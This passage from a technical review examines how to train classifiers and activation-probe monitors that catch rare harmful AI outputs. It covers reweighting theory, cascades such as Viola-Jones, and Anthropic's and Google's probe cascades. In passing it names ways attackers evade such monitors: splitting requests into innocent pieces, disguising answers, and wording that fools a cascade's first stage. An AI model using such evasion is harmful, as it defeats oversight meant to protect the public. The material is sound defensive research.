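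In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) attribute the fading effect of reweighting to the shape of the loss. The cross-entropy penalty on a correctly classified example falls exponentially as its score grows, so multiplying the penalty by a weight w is equivalent to shifting the score by a fixed ln w, which becomes negligible as scores get large. They note that the effect of logit adjustment fades for the same reason unless the engineer regularises the network or stops training early.

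Their alternative is a loss that falls only as a power of the score, such as 1 ÷ s. In the one-feature example, a weight of 9 with this loss puts the best boundary at 1 for any large steepness. On images, this loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. But under their theory, the weight should be the cube of the class ratio, which is about a trillion in the running example. The theory also assumes that both classes are equally common in testing, whereas harmful outputs are rare in deployment.

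*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and found that the effect of weighting disappeared after about 230 epochs. An L2 penalty again restored some of the effect when the classes were balanced. But when one class was 4 to 16 times as common as the other, neither weights alone nor weights with an L2 penalty corrected the network's bias toward the common class. Vo ran each setting only three times. Byrd and Lipton had found that weights failed in the same way on imbalanced photographs, but that removing images from one class clearly changed a network's predictions. They suggest undersampling as a possible alternative when the training set is large enough.

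These experiments mostly measured how many cases a network assigns to each class at a fixed threshold. Fading matters less to a company that sets its monitor's threshold separately and needs training only to improve how the monitor ranks exchanges.

### Six strategies on safety classifiers

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared imbalance methods on data much closer to a monitor's. They gave about 6,000 requests, roughly half of them labelled malicious, to seven open-weight language models. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Two people checked 1,050 of the 41,944 exchanges, and they and Gemini all gave the same label for 90% of those. Because the models refused or deflected most malicious requests, 1,535 exchanges (3.7%) were harmful.

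They then fine-tuned five classifiers. Llama Guard and WildGuard are guard models built on large language models. DeBERTa and Prompt-Guard-2 are smaller text classifiers, and LAYA adds a small decision layer to a text encoder. For each, they tried six strategies: standard cross-entropy, weighted cross-entropy, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. Oversampling and undersampling both raised the harmful share of the training data to 20%. They chose the strategy with the highest recall on a validation set and broke near-ties by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall.

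The table gives test results for the chosen strategies. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the precision averaged over all recall levels, and a random ranking would score about 0.036 here.

| Classifier | Chosen strategy | Area before fine-tuning | Area after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Weighted cross-entropy | 0.252 | 0.885 | 75% | 88% |
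| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 60% | 72% |
| WildGuard 7B | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 58% | 76% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard cross-entropy | 0.076 | 0.683 | 64% | 76% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 61% | 75% |

Fine-tuning helped every classifier, but no single strategy was best for all of them. Plain fine-tuning worked best for DeBERTa, although Mishra and colleagues write that it works poorly under this imbalance. Undersampling and weighted oversampling weren't best for any classifier. The study reports test scores only for each classifier's best strategy, so it doesn't show how much any strategy gained over plain fine-tuning. Llama Guard's lead could come from the weighted loss or from the model itself.

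Chance may also have affected the choices. The validation set held about 190 harmful exchanges, so a recall of 75% has a standard error of about three percentage points, which is larger than the two-point margin that counted as a tie. Repeating the selection with different exchanges might well lead to different choices.

The information available to the classifier had a larger and clearer effect. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response at test time, the area under the curve dropped from 0.885 to 0.052 for the fine-tuned Llama Guard and fell by between 0.19 and 0.31 for the other four.

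Harmful examples are about 360 times as common in this study as in the running example. Llama Guard's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same rates would give 0.8% precision instead of 75%. The true precision might be higher, because ordinary traffic contains fewer malicious requests with harmless answers, which are probably among the hardest negatives. But a ranking of imbalance methods at 3.7% prevalence is weak evidence about which would do best at 0.01%.

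### What a linear classifier learns from a few positives

Logistic regression is a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, and many probes are of this type. In 2007, the statistician Art Owen worked out what happens to it when the number of negatives grows without limit while the number of positives stays fixed. The constant term in the score falls towards minus infinity, since harm becomes ever rarer. The feature weights, β, settle at finite values. As Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, restate the result, they solve

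average of (x × e^(β·x)) ÷ average of e^(β·x) = mean of the positives

where both averages are over the negatives. In words, β describes how strongly to favour negatives in some direction so that their weighted average coincides with the average positive.

The positives affect this equation only through their mean, so their number and how they are distributed around the mean make no difference. Repeating each positive ten times leaves the mean unchanged, so any fixed class weight changes only the constant term, which is equivalent to shifting the threshold. The result does not cover a weight set to the class ratio, because that weight grows with the number of negatives.

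If the negatives follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the solution for a single feature is simple:

β = (mean of the positives − μ) ÷ σ²

This is a problem when harmful examples form several distinct clusters. Suppose harmless exchanges have two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One kind of harm, such as malware, is centred on (4, 0), and another, such as poisons, on (0, 4). The feature weights then equal the mean of whatever harmful examples the engineer has collected. The last two columns show how many harmless exchanges score higher than a typical case of each kind.

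| Training positives | Feature weights | Harmless exchanges above the malware centre | Harmless exchanges above the poisons centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 malware, 50 poisons | (2, 2) | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 90 malware, 10 poisons | (3.6, 0.4) | 0.0035% | 33% |
| 100 malware | (4, 0) | 0.0032% | 50% |

With ten poison examples out of a hundred, the classifier is nearly useless against poisons, since it scores a third of harmless exchanges as more suspicious than a typical poison case. An equal mix does better, but a threshold that catches about half of each kind would still raise some 2,300 false alarms in the running example. Two separate classifiers, one per kind of harm, would catch the same share with about 60 false alarms. This supports Anthropic's practice of running guard models that each detect one type of violation. If the positives lay on opposite sides of the negatives, at −4 and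 +4 on one feature, their mean would be zero and a single linear classifier would learn nothing.

The theorem requires negatives on all sides of the positives' mean, a condition that fails when a hyperplane separates the classes, as one often can with thousands of activation values. It also describes the limit of infinitely many negatives, and Goldman and Zhang found that convergence to it can be slow. By their formula, if the means of the positives and negatives are three standard deviations apart on a single feature, the running example's 999,900 negatives determine a feature weight of 3 with a standard error of about 0.28. A network with hidden layers can represent several clusters at once, but it still needs enough examples of each to locate them.

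Changing the loss can retain more information about the positives. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (Glasserman and Li, 2021) extends Owen's limit to a wide family of losses. Losses whose weighting of low scores grows more slowly than exponentially have the same limit as logistic regression, so swapping one for another gains nothing under extreme imbalance. Exponential losses, including the one behind the ensemble method AdaBoost, have different limits. Their exponent controls the balance between false alarms and misses, and a larger exponent makes the result more sensitive to how the positives are distributed.

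Glasserman and Li also explain that the shared limiting classifier is the best possible one for a worst case, in which the positives follow whichever distribution with their mean is hardest to tell from the negatives. Preparing for that case is a sensible precaution when only the mean of the positives is known, but it wastes information when an engineer knows that they come in distinct kinds.

More traffic helps only if it brings more positives. In *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, Wang (2020) studied the case where both classes grow but positives become an ever smaller share of the data. In that case, the error in the estimated feature weights shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(number of positives). Increasing the labelled positives from 100 to 400 would halve the error, while quadrupling only the negatives would barely change it.

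An engineer can therefore discard most negatives at almost no cost, provided that those kept still far outnumber the positives. When features have little effect, Wang's formulas reduce to a simple rule: undersampling multiplies the variance of the estimates by

1 + (positives ÷ negatives kept)

Keeping one negative per positive doubles the variance, keeping ten adds 10%, and keeping a hundred adds 1%. Strongly predictive features require more negatives, because the informative ones are then the few that resemble positives, and a small random sample may miss them. Wang also found that oversampling positives takes more computation and can make the estimates less accurate.

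*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends these results to nonlinear models, including neural networks, and tests its methods on more than 300 billion records of online clicks. When storage or computing limits allow only a few negatives, the paper recommends keeping the suspicious ones at a higher rate and correcting each score for the rate used. For a monitor, this means running a rough first version over harmless traffic and keeping more of the exchanges it scores highly.

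### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

A company looking for a new form of misbehaviour may have only one to ten confirmed cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a probe can learn from so few. One task was to detect spam in Enron emails using activations from Gemma-2-9b. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

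They trained each probe on balanced data, with as many negatives as positives, and on imbalanced data, which added all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). They measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate and the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probe designs.

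| Test data | Positives in training | Gain in area | Gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Enron spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| MASK dishonesty | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| MASK dishonesty | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | 0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

With at most ten positives, the extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. But they lowered recall when Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on spam text messages. This may be because a probe trained on thousands of ordinary emails learns details of those emails that are of little use elsewhere. A monitor can avoid part of this problem by taking its negatives from the traffic it will later score, but its future positives may still differ from the few it trained on.

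The linear probes combined balanced class weights with an L2 penalty. Without the penalty, the class weights would eventually have stopped mattering in the spam task, because the 3,584 activation values from Gemma-2-9b are enough to separate so few emails perfectly. The study's attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, had no class weights, and their area under the curve was lower with the extra negatives.

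The benefit of extra negatives is consistent with Wang's conclusion that most negatives can be dropped, because balanced training keeps only one negative per positive, and Wang predicts a loss in that case. With one to ten positives, the estimates are so poor that doubling their variance visibly hurts performance. With 100 positives, doubling the variance may hardly change the ranking, which fits the much smaller gains in area at 50 to 150 positives. Wang's theorem also assumes a large number of positives, so it doesn't give a precise result for three. The experiment compared only the two extremes, so it doesn't show whether 200 negatives would have done as well as 1,750.

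Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked a language model, gpt-4o-mini, to write new spam from the real examples. They gave it all the existing positives, requested up to five more at a time, and rejected any batch that contained duplicates. For the five best designs, doubling the positives with these synthetic examples raised recall by 10.4 points and the area by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples. Across all 13 designs, tripling worked best. With ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally declined, especially when there were very few real examples. They suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's style.

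These synthetic positives have an advantage over SMOTE's because each is an actual text that the monitored model can process. But Tyagi and Heimersheim read the generated emails and found that some were very similar to each other. Spam is also familiar to language models, which have seen many varieties of it. For a form of misbehaviour that nobody has documented, the generated examples may all be variations on the one or two real cases, and a reviewer could not easily tell what is missing. A later section discusses new attack types, which raise the same difficulty.

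Both tasks were also easier than a monitor's task. The study included only emails that Gemma-2-9b could classify correctly when asked, and only questions that Llama could answer correctly. When harm is as rare as in the running example, a probe with good recall at a 1% false-positive rate still needs further screening to be usable.

Real examples from deployment appear to be especially valuable. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* describes probes that detect conversations with serious consequences. Without any training examples from the target data, their average area under the ROC curve was 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. These are few examples to label, but they have to include positives, and at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 a random sample of 256 exchanges would almost certainly contain none.

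### Distorted probabilities

Resampling the training data to balance the classes inflates the classifier's scores. It multiplies the estimated odds of harm by the original number of negatives per positive, which is 9,999 in the running example. An exchange with a true probability of harm of 1 in 10,000 then gets a score of 50%, and one with a true probability of 1% gets 99%.

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured this effect in medicine. They simulated patient data in 24 scenarios, 2,000 times each, and trained logistic regression with undersampling, oversampling, SMOTE or no correction. The overestimates they found, in units of log odds, match the calculation closely.

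| Share of patients with the condition | Predicted overestimate: ln(negatives per positive) | Median overestimate after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.7 or more |
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.1 or more |
| 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 or more |

Without correction, the median error was never more than 0.05. Balancing never raised the median area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks patients. Undersampling often lowered it, most of all when the condition was rare and the training set was small.

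The same pattern appeared in data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.80 for every method. At a threshold of 50%, the uncorrected models found only about 30% of malignant tumours, the kind of result that leads people to balance their data. Balancing raised this to around 70%, but so did lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in its training data. Doctors who relied on the balanced models' probabilities would have sent too many women for surgery, and at thresholds of 30% or more, using those models was worse than treating nobody.

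The study covers logistic regression with at most 24 features and conditions no rarer than 1%. Results for other classifiers are similar. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reports that in simulations of several machine-learning algorithms by Carriero and colleagues, models trained without correction were always at least as well calibrated as those trained on resampled data. *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction* reports results for real patients, about 11% of whom had the disease. SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.8 to 17.9 percentage points for logistic regression, and from 3.0 to 12.9 for XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees.

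Weighted losses have the same side effect as long as the weights have any influence. Focal loss distorts scores differently. With γ = 2, if an exchange has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 of being harmful, a score of about 3% minimises the expected loss.

This distortion matters when a company treats a score as a probability or compares scores from different monitors, but not when a monitor only ranks exchanges. A score of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 1 in 10,000 if the training data were balanced, but to about 4 in 10,000 if they were 20% harmful, as in the oversampled data that Mishra and colleagues used. An engineer who knows the class ratios in training and deployment can reverse the distortion, as the section on thresholds explains.

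## Reweighted ensembles and two-stage screening

An undersampled training set may miss the few harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones. Training each classifier in an ensemble on a different sample can reduce this risk. A cascade runs classifiers in sequence and stops as soon as one classifies an exchange as harmless. Anthropic's newest published monitor combines the two ideas.

### EasyEnsemble and BalanceCascade

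In 2009, Xu-Ying Liu, Jianxin Wu and Zhi-Hua Zhou published two ensemble methods for rare classes. The simpler one, EasyEnsemble, has three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of negatives as large as the set of positives.
2. Train a classifier on this sample and all the positives.
3. Repeat with new samples, then add up the scores of all the classifiers.

In the running example, ten repetitions would use 1,000 negatives, although each classifier would train on only 200 examples.

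Each of these classifiers is an ensemble built by AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers one after another. After each round, AdaBoost computes ε, the weighted share of examples that the latest classifier got wrong, and multiplies the weights of the correctly classified examples by ε ÷ (1 − ε). If ε is 20%, those weights shrink to a quarter. The misclassified examples then hold half the total weight, so they have more influence on how the next classifier is trained. In the final vote, each simple classifier has a weight of ln((1 − ε) ÷ ε), so the more accurate ones count for more.

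EasyEnsemble reduces the noise from sampling the negatives. By the simple rule in the previous section, averaging ten linear classifiers, each trained on a balanced sample, cuts the excess variance from 100% to about 10%, the same as training a single classifier with 1,000 negatives. Averaging does not reduce the noise from the positives, because every classifier trains on the same 100.

BalanceCascade picks its negatives deliberately. After training each classifier, it sets the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flags a fixed share f of the remaining negatives, and it discards the rest. For T classifiers, the share is

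f = (positives ÷ negatives)^(1 ÷ (T − 1))

With five classifiers, the running example gives f = (100 ÷ 999,900)^¼, or 10%. The negatives shrink from 999,900 to about 100,000, then 10,000, 1,000 and 100, so the fifth classifier trains on the 100 that look most like harm. Despite its name, BalanceCascade adds up all the scores when it classifies a new case, as EasyEnsemble does.

This selection is risky when some labels are wrong. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the negatives, ten in all, are harmful exchanges that nobody noticed. If each classifier flags 95% of them, about eight remain after all four rounds of discarding, and they make up 8% of the negatives that the last classifier trains on. A company that treats unflagged traffic as harmless would therefore be training its last classifier to pass some of the harmful exchanges it is meant to catch.

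Liu, Wu and Zhou tested both methods on 16 public data sets. They reported that both scored higher than many existing methods on area under the ROC curve, F1 and geometric mean, and took about as long to train as plain undersampling. The data sets had at most a few dozen negatives per positive, so these results are weak evidence about performance at a ratio of 9,999 to 1.

### A cascade for very rare faces

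Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, describe a face detector that checks square windows of many sizes all over an image. It scanned about 75 million windows in 130 test images, which contained 507 faces. That is one face per 148,000 windows, about fifteen times rarer than harm in the running example, although several overlapping windows can contain the same face.

A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and raised one false alarm per 14,084 windows. At that rate, it would raise more than 5,000 false alarms in the 130 test images. Viola and Jones wanted a rate closer to one in a million, but adding features would have made every window slower to check.

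Their cascade starts with a two-feature classifier whose threshold is low enough to keep almost every face while rejecting about half of the other windows. The next classifier uses ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces. A window counts as a face only if it passes all 38 stages. Together the stages have 6,060 features, but the system computes an average of only eight per window.

The performance of a cascade follows from that of its stages:

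recall = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K

Here dᵢ and fᵢ are the recall and false-positive rate of stage i on the windows that reach it. Ten stages with 99% recall and a 30% false-positive rate would together have 90% recall and about six false alarms per million windows. The formulas are exact only with these conditional rates. The negative windows that reach a later stage are those that every earlier stage misclassified, so for a given recall the later stage has a higher false-positive rate than it would on random windows.

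The system found 91.4% of the faces in the test images with 50 false alarms, so about nine in ten of its detections were right. Raising recall to 94.1% increased the false alarms to 422. High precision is therefore possible even for a target rarer than one in 100,000. But upright faces share a layout of eyes, nose and cheeks, while harmful exchanges have no such common pattern. The people in the test images also weren't trying to avoid detection, as some users of a deployed model may be.

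The cascade mainly saves computation. Viola and Jones found little difference in accuracy between a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers and a single 200-feature classifier, but the cascade was nearly ten times faster. However, they trained the single classifier on the examples collected for all ten stages, and they acknowledge that those examples might have been difficult to choose without the cascade.

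Viola and Jones found negatives for each new stage of their face detector by running the existing stages over 9,500 images without faces, which contained about 350 million windows, and keeping up to 6,000 false alarms. This resembles BalanceCascade, except that every negative was guaranteed to be correctly labelled. A company has no large body of live traffic that it knows to be free of harm, so it would have to check the hardest negatives by hand or with a stronger classifier before training on them.

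### Keeping recall high in the early stages

An early stage should miss almost no positives, so its training should penalize a miss much more than a false alarm. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* explains why the obvious method, starting AdaBoost with a larger weight on the positives, has little effect in the version Viola and Jones used.

In that version, each simple classifier divides the examples into two groups and gives each group the score ½ ln(W₊ ÷ W₋), where W₊ and W₋ are the total weights of the group's positives and negatives. AdaBoost then multiplies each positive's weight by e^(−score) and each negative's by e^(score). In each group, both totals become √(W₊ × W₋), so after one round the two classes have equal weight, whatever weights they started with. Only the first simple classifier reflects the higher cost, and the others train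 as if both errors were equally bad. The effect of class weights also fades in neural networks, but there it fades because the network fits the training data perfectly.

Asymmetric AdaBoost spreads the extra weight over all the rounds. For a cost ratio of 16 and four rounds, it doubles the relative weight of the positives before each round instead of multiplying it by 16 once. Viola and Jones trained four-feature classifiers on 1,500 faces and 5,000 other image patches. At 99% recall, Asymmetric AdaBoost raised about 20% fewer false alarms than a single adjustment at the start. In complete face detectors, it halved the false alarms at 91% recall. Viola and Jones call this comparison risky because the early stages of each cascade determined which negatives its later stages trained on.

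RUSBoost, another boosting method for rare classes, discards a new random selection of negatives in every round instead of changing the weights. For a company, penalizing missed harmful outputs more than false alarms makes most sense in a small first-stage classifier, which has to reach very high recall with little computation.

### Two stages on a million exchanges

Suppose a monitor for the running example has two stages, each with 95% recall. The first has a 5% false-positive rate and the second 1%, each measured separately on ordinary traffic. The table shows how many exchanges remain in two cases, one where the stages' errors are independent and one where the second stage flags 10% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, rather than 1%.

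| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| Flagged by both, independent errors | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Flagged by both, 10% of harmless exchanges pass | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The result in the last row can occur without a worse second-stage classifier. On its own, this classifier would flag 9,999 harmless exchanges. If its errors are independent of the first stage's, the first stage sends on only 5% of those exchanges. If both stages react to the same things, such as the name of a toxin, the share could be half, which gives the 5,000 false alarms in the table. With complete overlap, the first stage would remove none of the 9,999 false alarms.

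Overlapping misses, by contrast, raise recall. A harmful exchange escapes if either stage clears it, so if each stage catches 95 of 100 harmful exchanges, combined recall is about 90% when the misses are independent but 95% when both stages miss the same five. An engineer who multiplies separately measured rates will therefore slightly underestimate recall and may greatly overestimate precision. Measuring the second stage on exchanges that the first has flagged avoids both errors.

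### Anthropic's route to a cheaper classifier

Cunningham and colleagues found two ways to evade Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer. Scoring the response together with the request makes both attacks harder, because the response often combines the pieces and the request helps to explain a disguised answer. But the classifier that did this, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, needed 50% more computation than the earlier pair.

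They next built a two-stage cascade with newer models. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade therefore cost 33% + 10% = 43% as much as running the larger classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that cost, so the best way to save more was to make it cheaper.

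OpenAI also uses a two-stage design, but its first stage checks for a topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's checks for jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to produce harmful answers despite its safeguards.

In the final system, a linear probe screens exchanges first, using activations from all the model's layers. The labels complicate training because they apply to whole exchanges, while the probe must score every token. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary cross-entropy would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score.

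Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They then weighted the loss at each token by the exponential of the averaged score, z̄_t:

weight of token t = e^(z̄_t) ÷ (sum of e^(z̄) over all tokens)

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.07, because the probe gave a high score when the harm appeared. With equal weights the loss would be 2.1, and training would push up the scores of the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0, almost all of it from the one wrongly high score. This suits a monitor that can stop a response at any token, because a single false alarm is enough to block a good answer.

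In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with a running average, which requires storing only one number. By the study's estimate, an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

The probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier, and almost as many as the one based on Haiku 4.5, in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Every classifier was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were aimed at other systems, so the test doesn't measure recall on attacks designed to fool this probe.

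### Averaging a probe with a language model

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the final system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On the old attacks, this combination did substantially better than either part alone, and better than an ensemble of two language-model classifiers that needed more computation. For each pair, Cunningham and colleagues chose the mixing weight that let through the fewest attacks in the test set, so the measured gains are somewhat too high. The bias is probably small for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well.

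Ensembles help only when their members make different mistakes. Viola and Jones trained three face detectors with different negative examples and settings. Requiring two of the three to agree raised recall only from 91.4% to 92.1% at 50 false alarms. If three detectors with 91.4% recall made independent errors, at least two would agree on 98% of faces. Viola and Jones attribute the modest gain to correlated errors, and their detectors all used the same kind of features.

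A probe and a separate language model differ more than two language-model classifiers do, because the probe uses the monitored model's activations and the separate model uses the text. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's scores and the language model's scores had a lower rank correlation than the scores of the two language-model classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This lower correlation is better evidence of diversity than the fact that several copies of a classifier were trained on different samples of negatives, as in EasyEnsemble.

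### Live traffic and red-team results

From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the final system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it obtains answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer giving at least half the detail that an unprotected model would. Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000.

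| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks per 1,000 queries | Computation relative to the earlier pair | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

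The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Part of this reduction came from newer models and a more efficient pipeline, which cut the larger classifier's computation to a third before any screening. Replacing the small first-stage classifier with the probe then cut the cascade's computation by a factor of eight.

The reduction in false alarms is smaller than in the study's headline comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for its first system. But their own rebuilt version of that first system refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

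The refusal rates also suggest that the stages make many of the same errors. The single exchange classifier and the second stage of the cascade were both tuned to flag 0.1% of WildChat. If the first stage's errors had been independent, passing on only 10% of traffic would have removed about 90% of the false alarms. But the refusal rate was 0.038% without the first stage and 0.036% with it. The two systems used different versions of the larger classifier, and some refusals may have been correct, so the comparison is only a rough measure of shared errors. It does fit the face-detection result that a cascade saves computation without making classification much more accurate.

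None of the live figures measures recall, since the study reports no labels for the traffic that the system let through.

The red-team counts are too small for a firm ranking. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the last would occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for scoring whole exchanges is stronger. The three systems that do so had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, while the earlier pair had 13 in 695,000. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than 5% of the time. But the systems also protected different Claude models, and for the last two systems Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and revised the rewards.

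The number of jailbreaks per thousand queries describes how hard it was for these red-teamers to find one, a difficulty discussed in a later section. It is also not a miss rate, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it.

### Google's probes and the uncertain middle

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends those in between to a language model. The system looks for requests for help with cyberattacks and scores only the user's input.

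The language model therefore cannot correct the probe's most confident false alarms. When harm is as rare as in the running example, the upper threshold must be extremely strict, because every harmless exchange above it is a false alarm with no second check. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, every exchange above the probe's threshold gets a second score.

The table gives error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to classify requests. The selected probe is the one the Google DeepMind team chose for its cascade.

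| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in very long prompts | Missed disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |

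The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so one harmful request in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens hardly changes the average. Taking the highest score of any token avoids this dilution, but a long prompt has more harmless tokens that could score high. One probe of that type missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times as much compute to train.

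To compare systems, the team combined these error rates into one weighted average, with weights of 50 for the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. By this measure, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could do better than Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

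*Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* adds evidence that probes and language models make different errors. At a 1% false-positive rate, its best probe had 43% recall and its best language model had 55%. Adding a small language model to the probe improved the result, even though that model was weaker than the probe.

However, its routing rule would fail on live traffic. The rule sends the exchanges closest to the median score to the language model, which made sense when half of the test cases were positive. In the running example, the median exchange is harmless. If the probe ranks most of the 100 harmful exchanges in the top few percent, a rule that escalates the middle 10% escalates none of those. A monitor for rare harm has to escalate the exchanges with the highest scores instead.

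### Shared failures under attack

Face detectors reject easy cases early using little compute, and this approach carries over well to deployment monitoring because most traffic is easy to clear. The assumption that errors are independent fits monitoring poorly, and deliberate evasion makes the fit worse.

In a cascade, an attacker has to fool only one stage. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful exchanges come from users who have found wording that the first stage flags only 10% of the time. Even a perfect second stage catches only two of the 20, because the other 18 never reach it. A company can lower the first stage's threshold to send more traffic to the second, which takes more computation, or send the second stage a random sample of cleared exchanges to learn what the first one misses.

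An attacker must fool both classifiers to get past an ensemble that flags an exchange when either one does, but a disguise that works on one often works on the other. In the Google DeepMind table, the disguised attacks were requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. The rewriting raised Flash's miss rate from 8.6% to 20.7% and the selected probe's from 8.6% to 42.5%.

This common cause produces correlated errors even if the two classifiers err independently on each kind of attack. With equal numbers of plain and disguised attacks, Flash would miss 14.6% and the probe 25.5%. Multiplying these rates predicts that 3.7% of attacks evade both, but the true share would be 4.8%. An attacker who uses only the disguise would evade both 8.8% of the time, and one who keeps searching for wording that evades both could succeed more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*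 states that its methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Red-teaming results for Anthropic's two-stage cascade depend heavily on who is searching for jailbreaks. In the bounty programme, nobody found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues give no corresponding result for the final system.

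## Test measures and what they predict for live traffic

Published evaluations often summarize a classifier's performance with one number, calculated on a test set where harmful outputs are far more common than in live traffic. As harmful outputs become rarer, some of these measures stay the same and others fall sharply, even though the classifier has not changed.

### Two curves from the same scores

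The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's recall against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a random ranking, whose curve follows the diagonal, and 1 for a perfect ranking.

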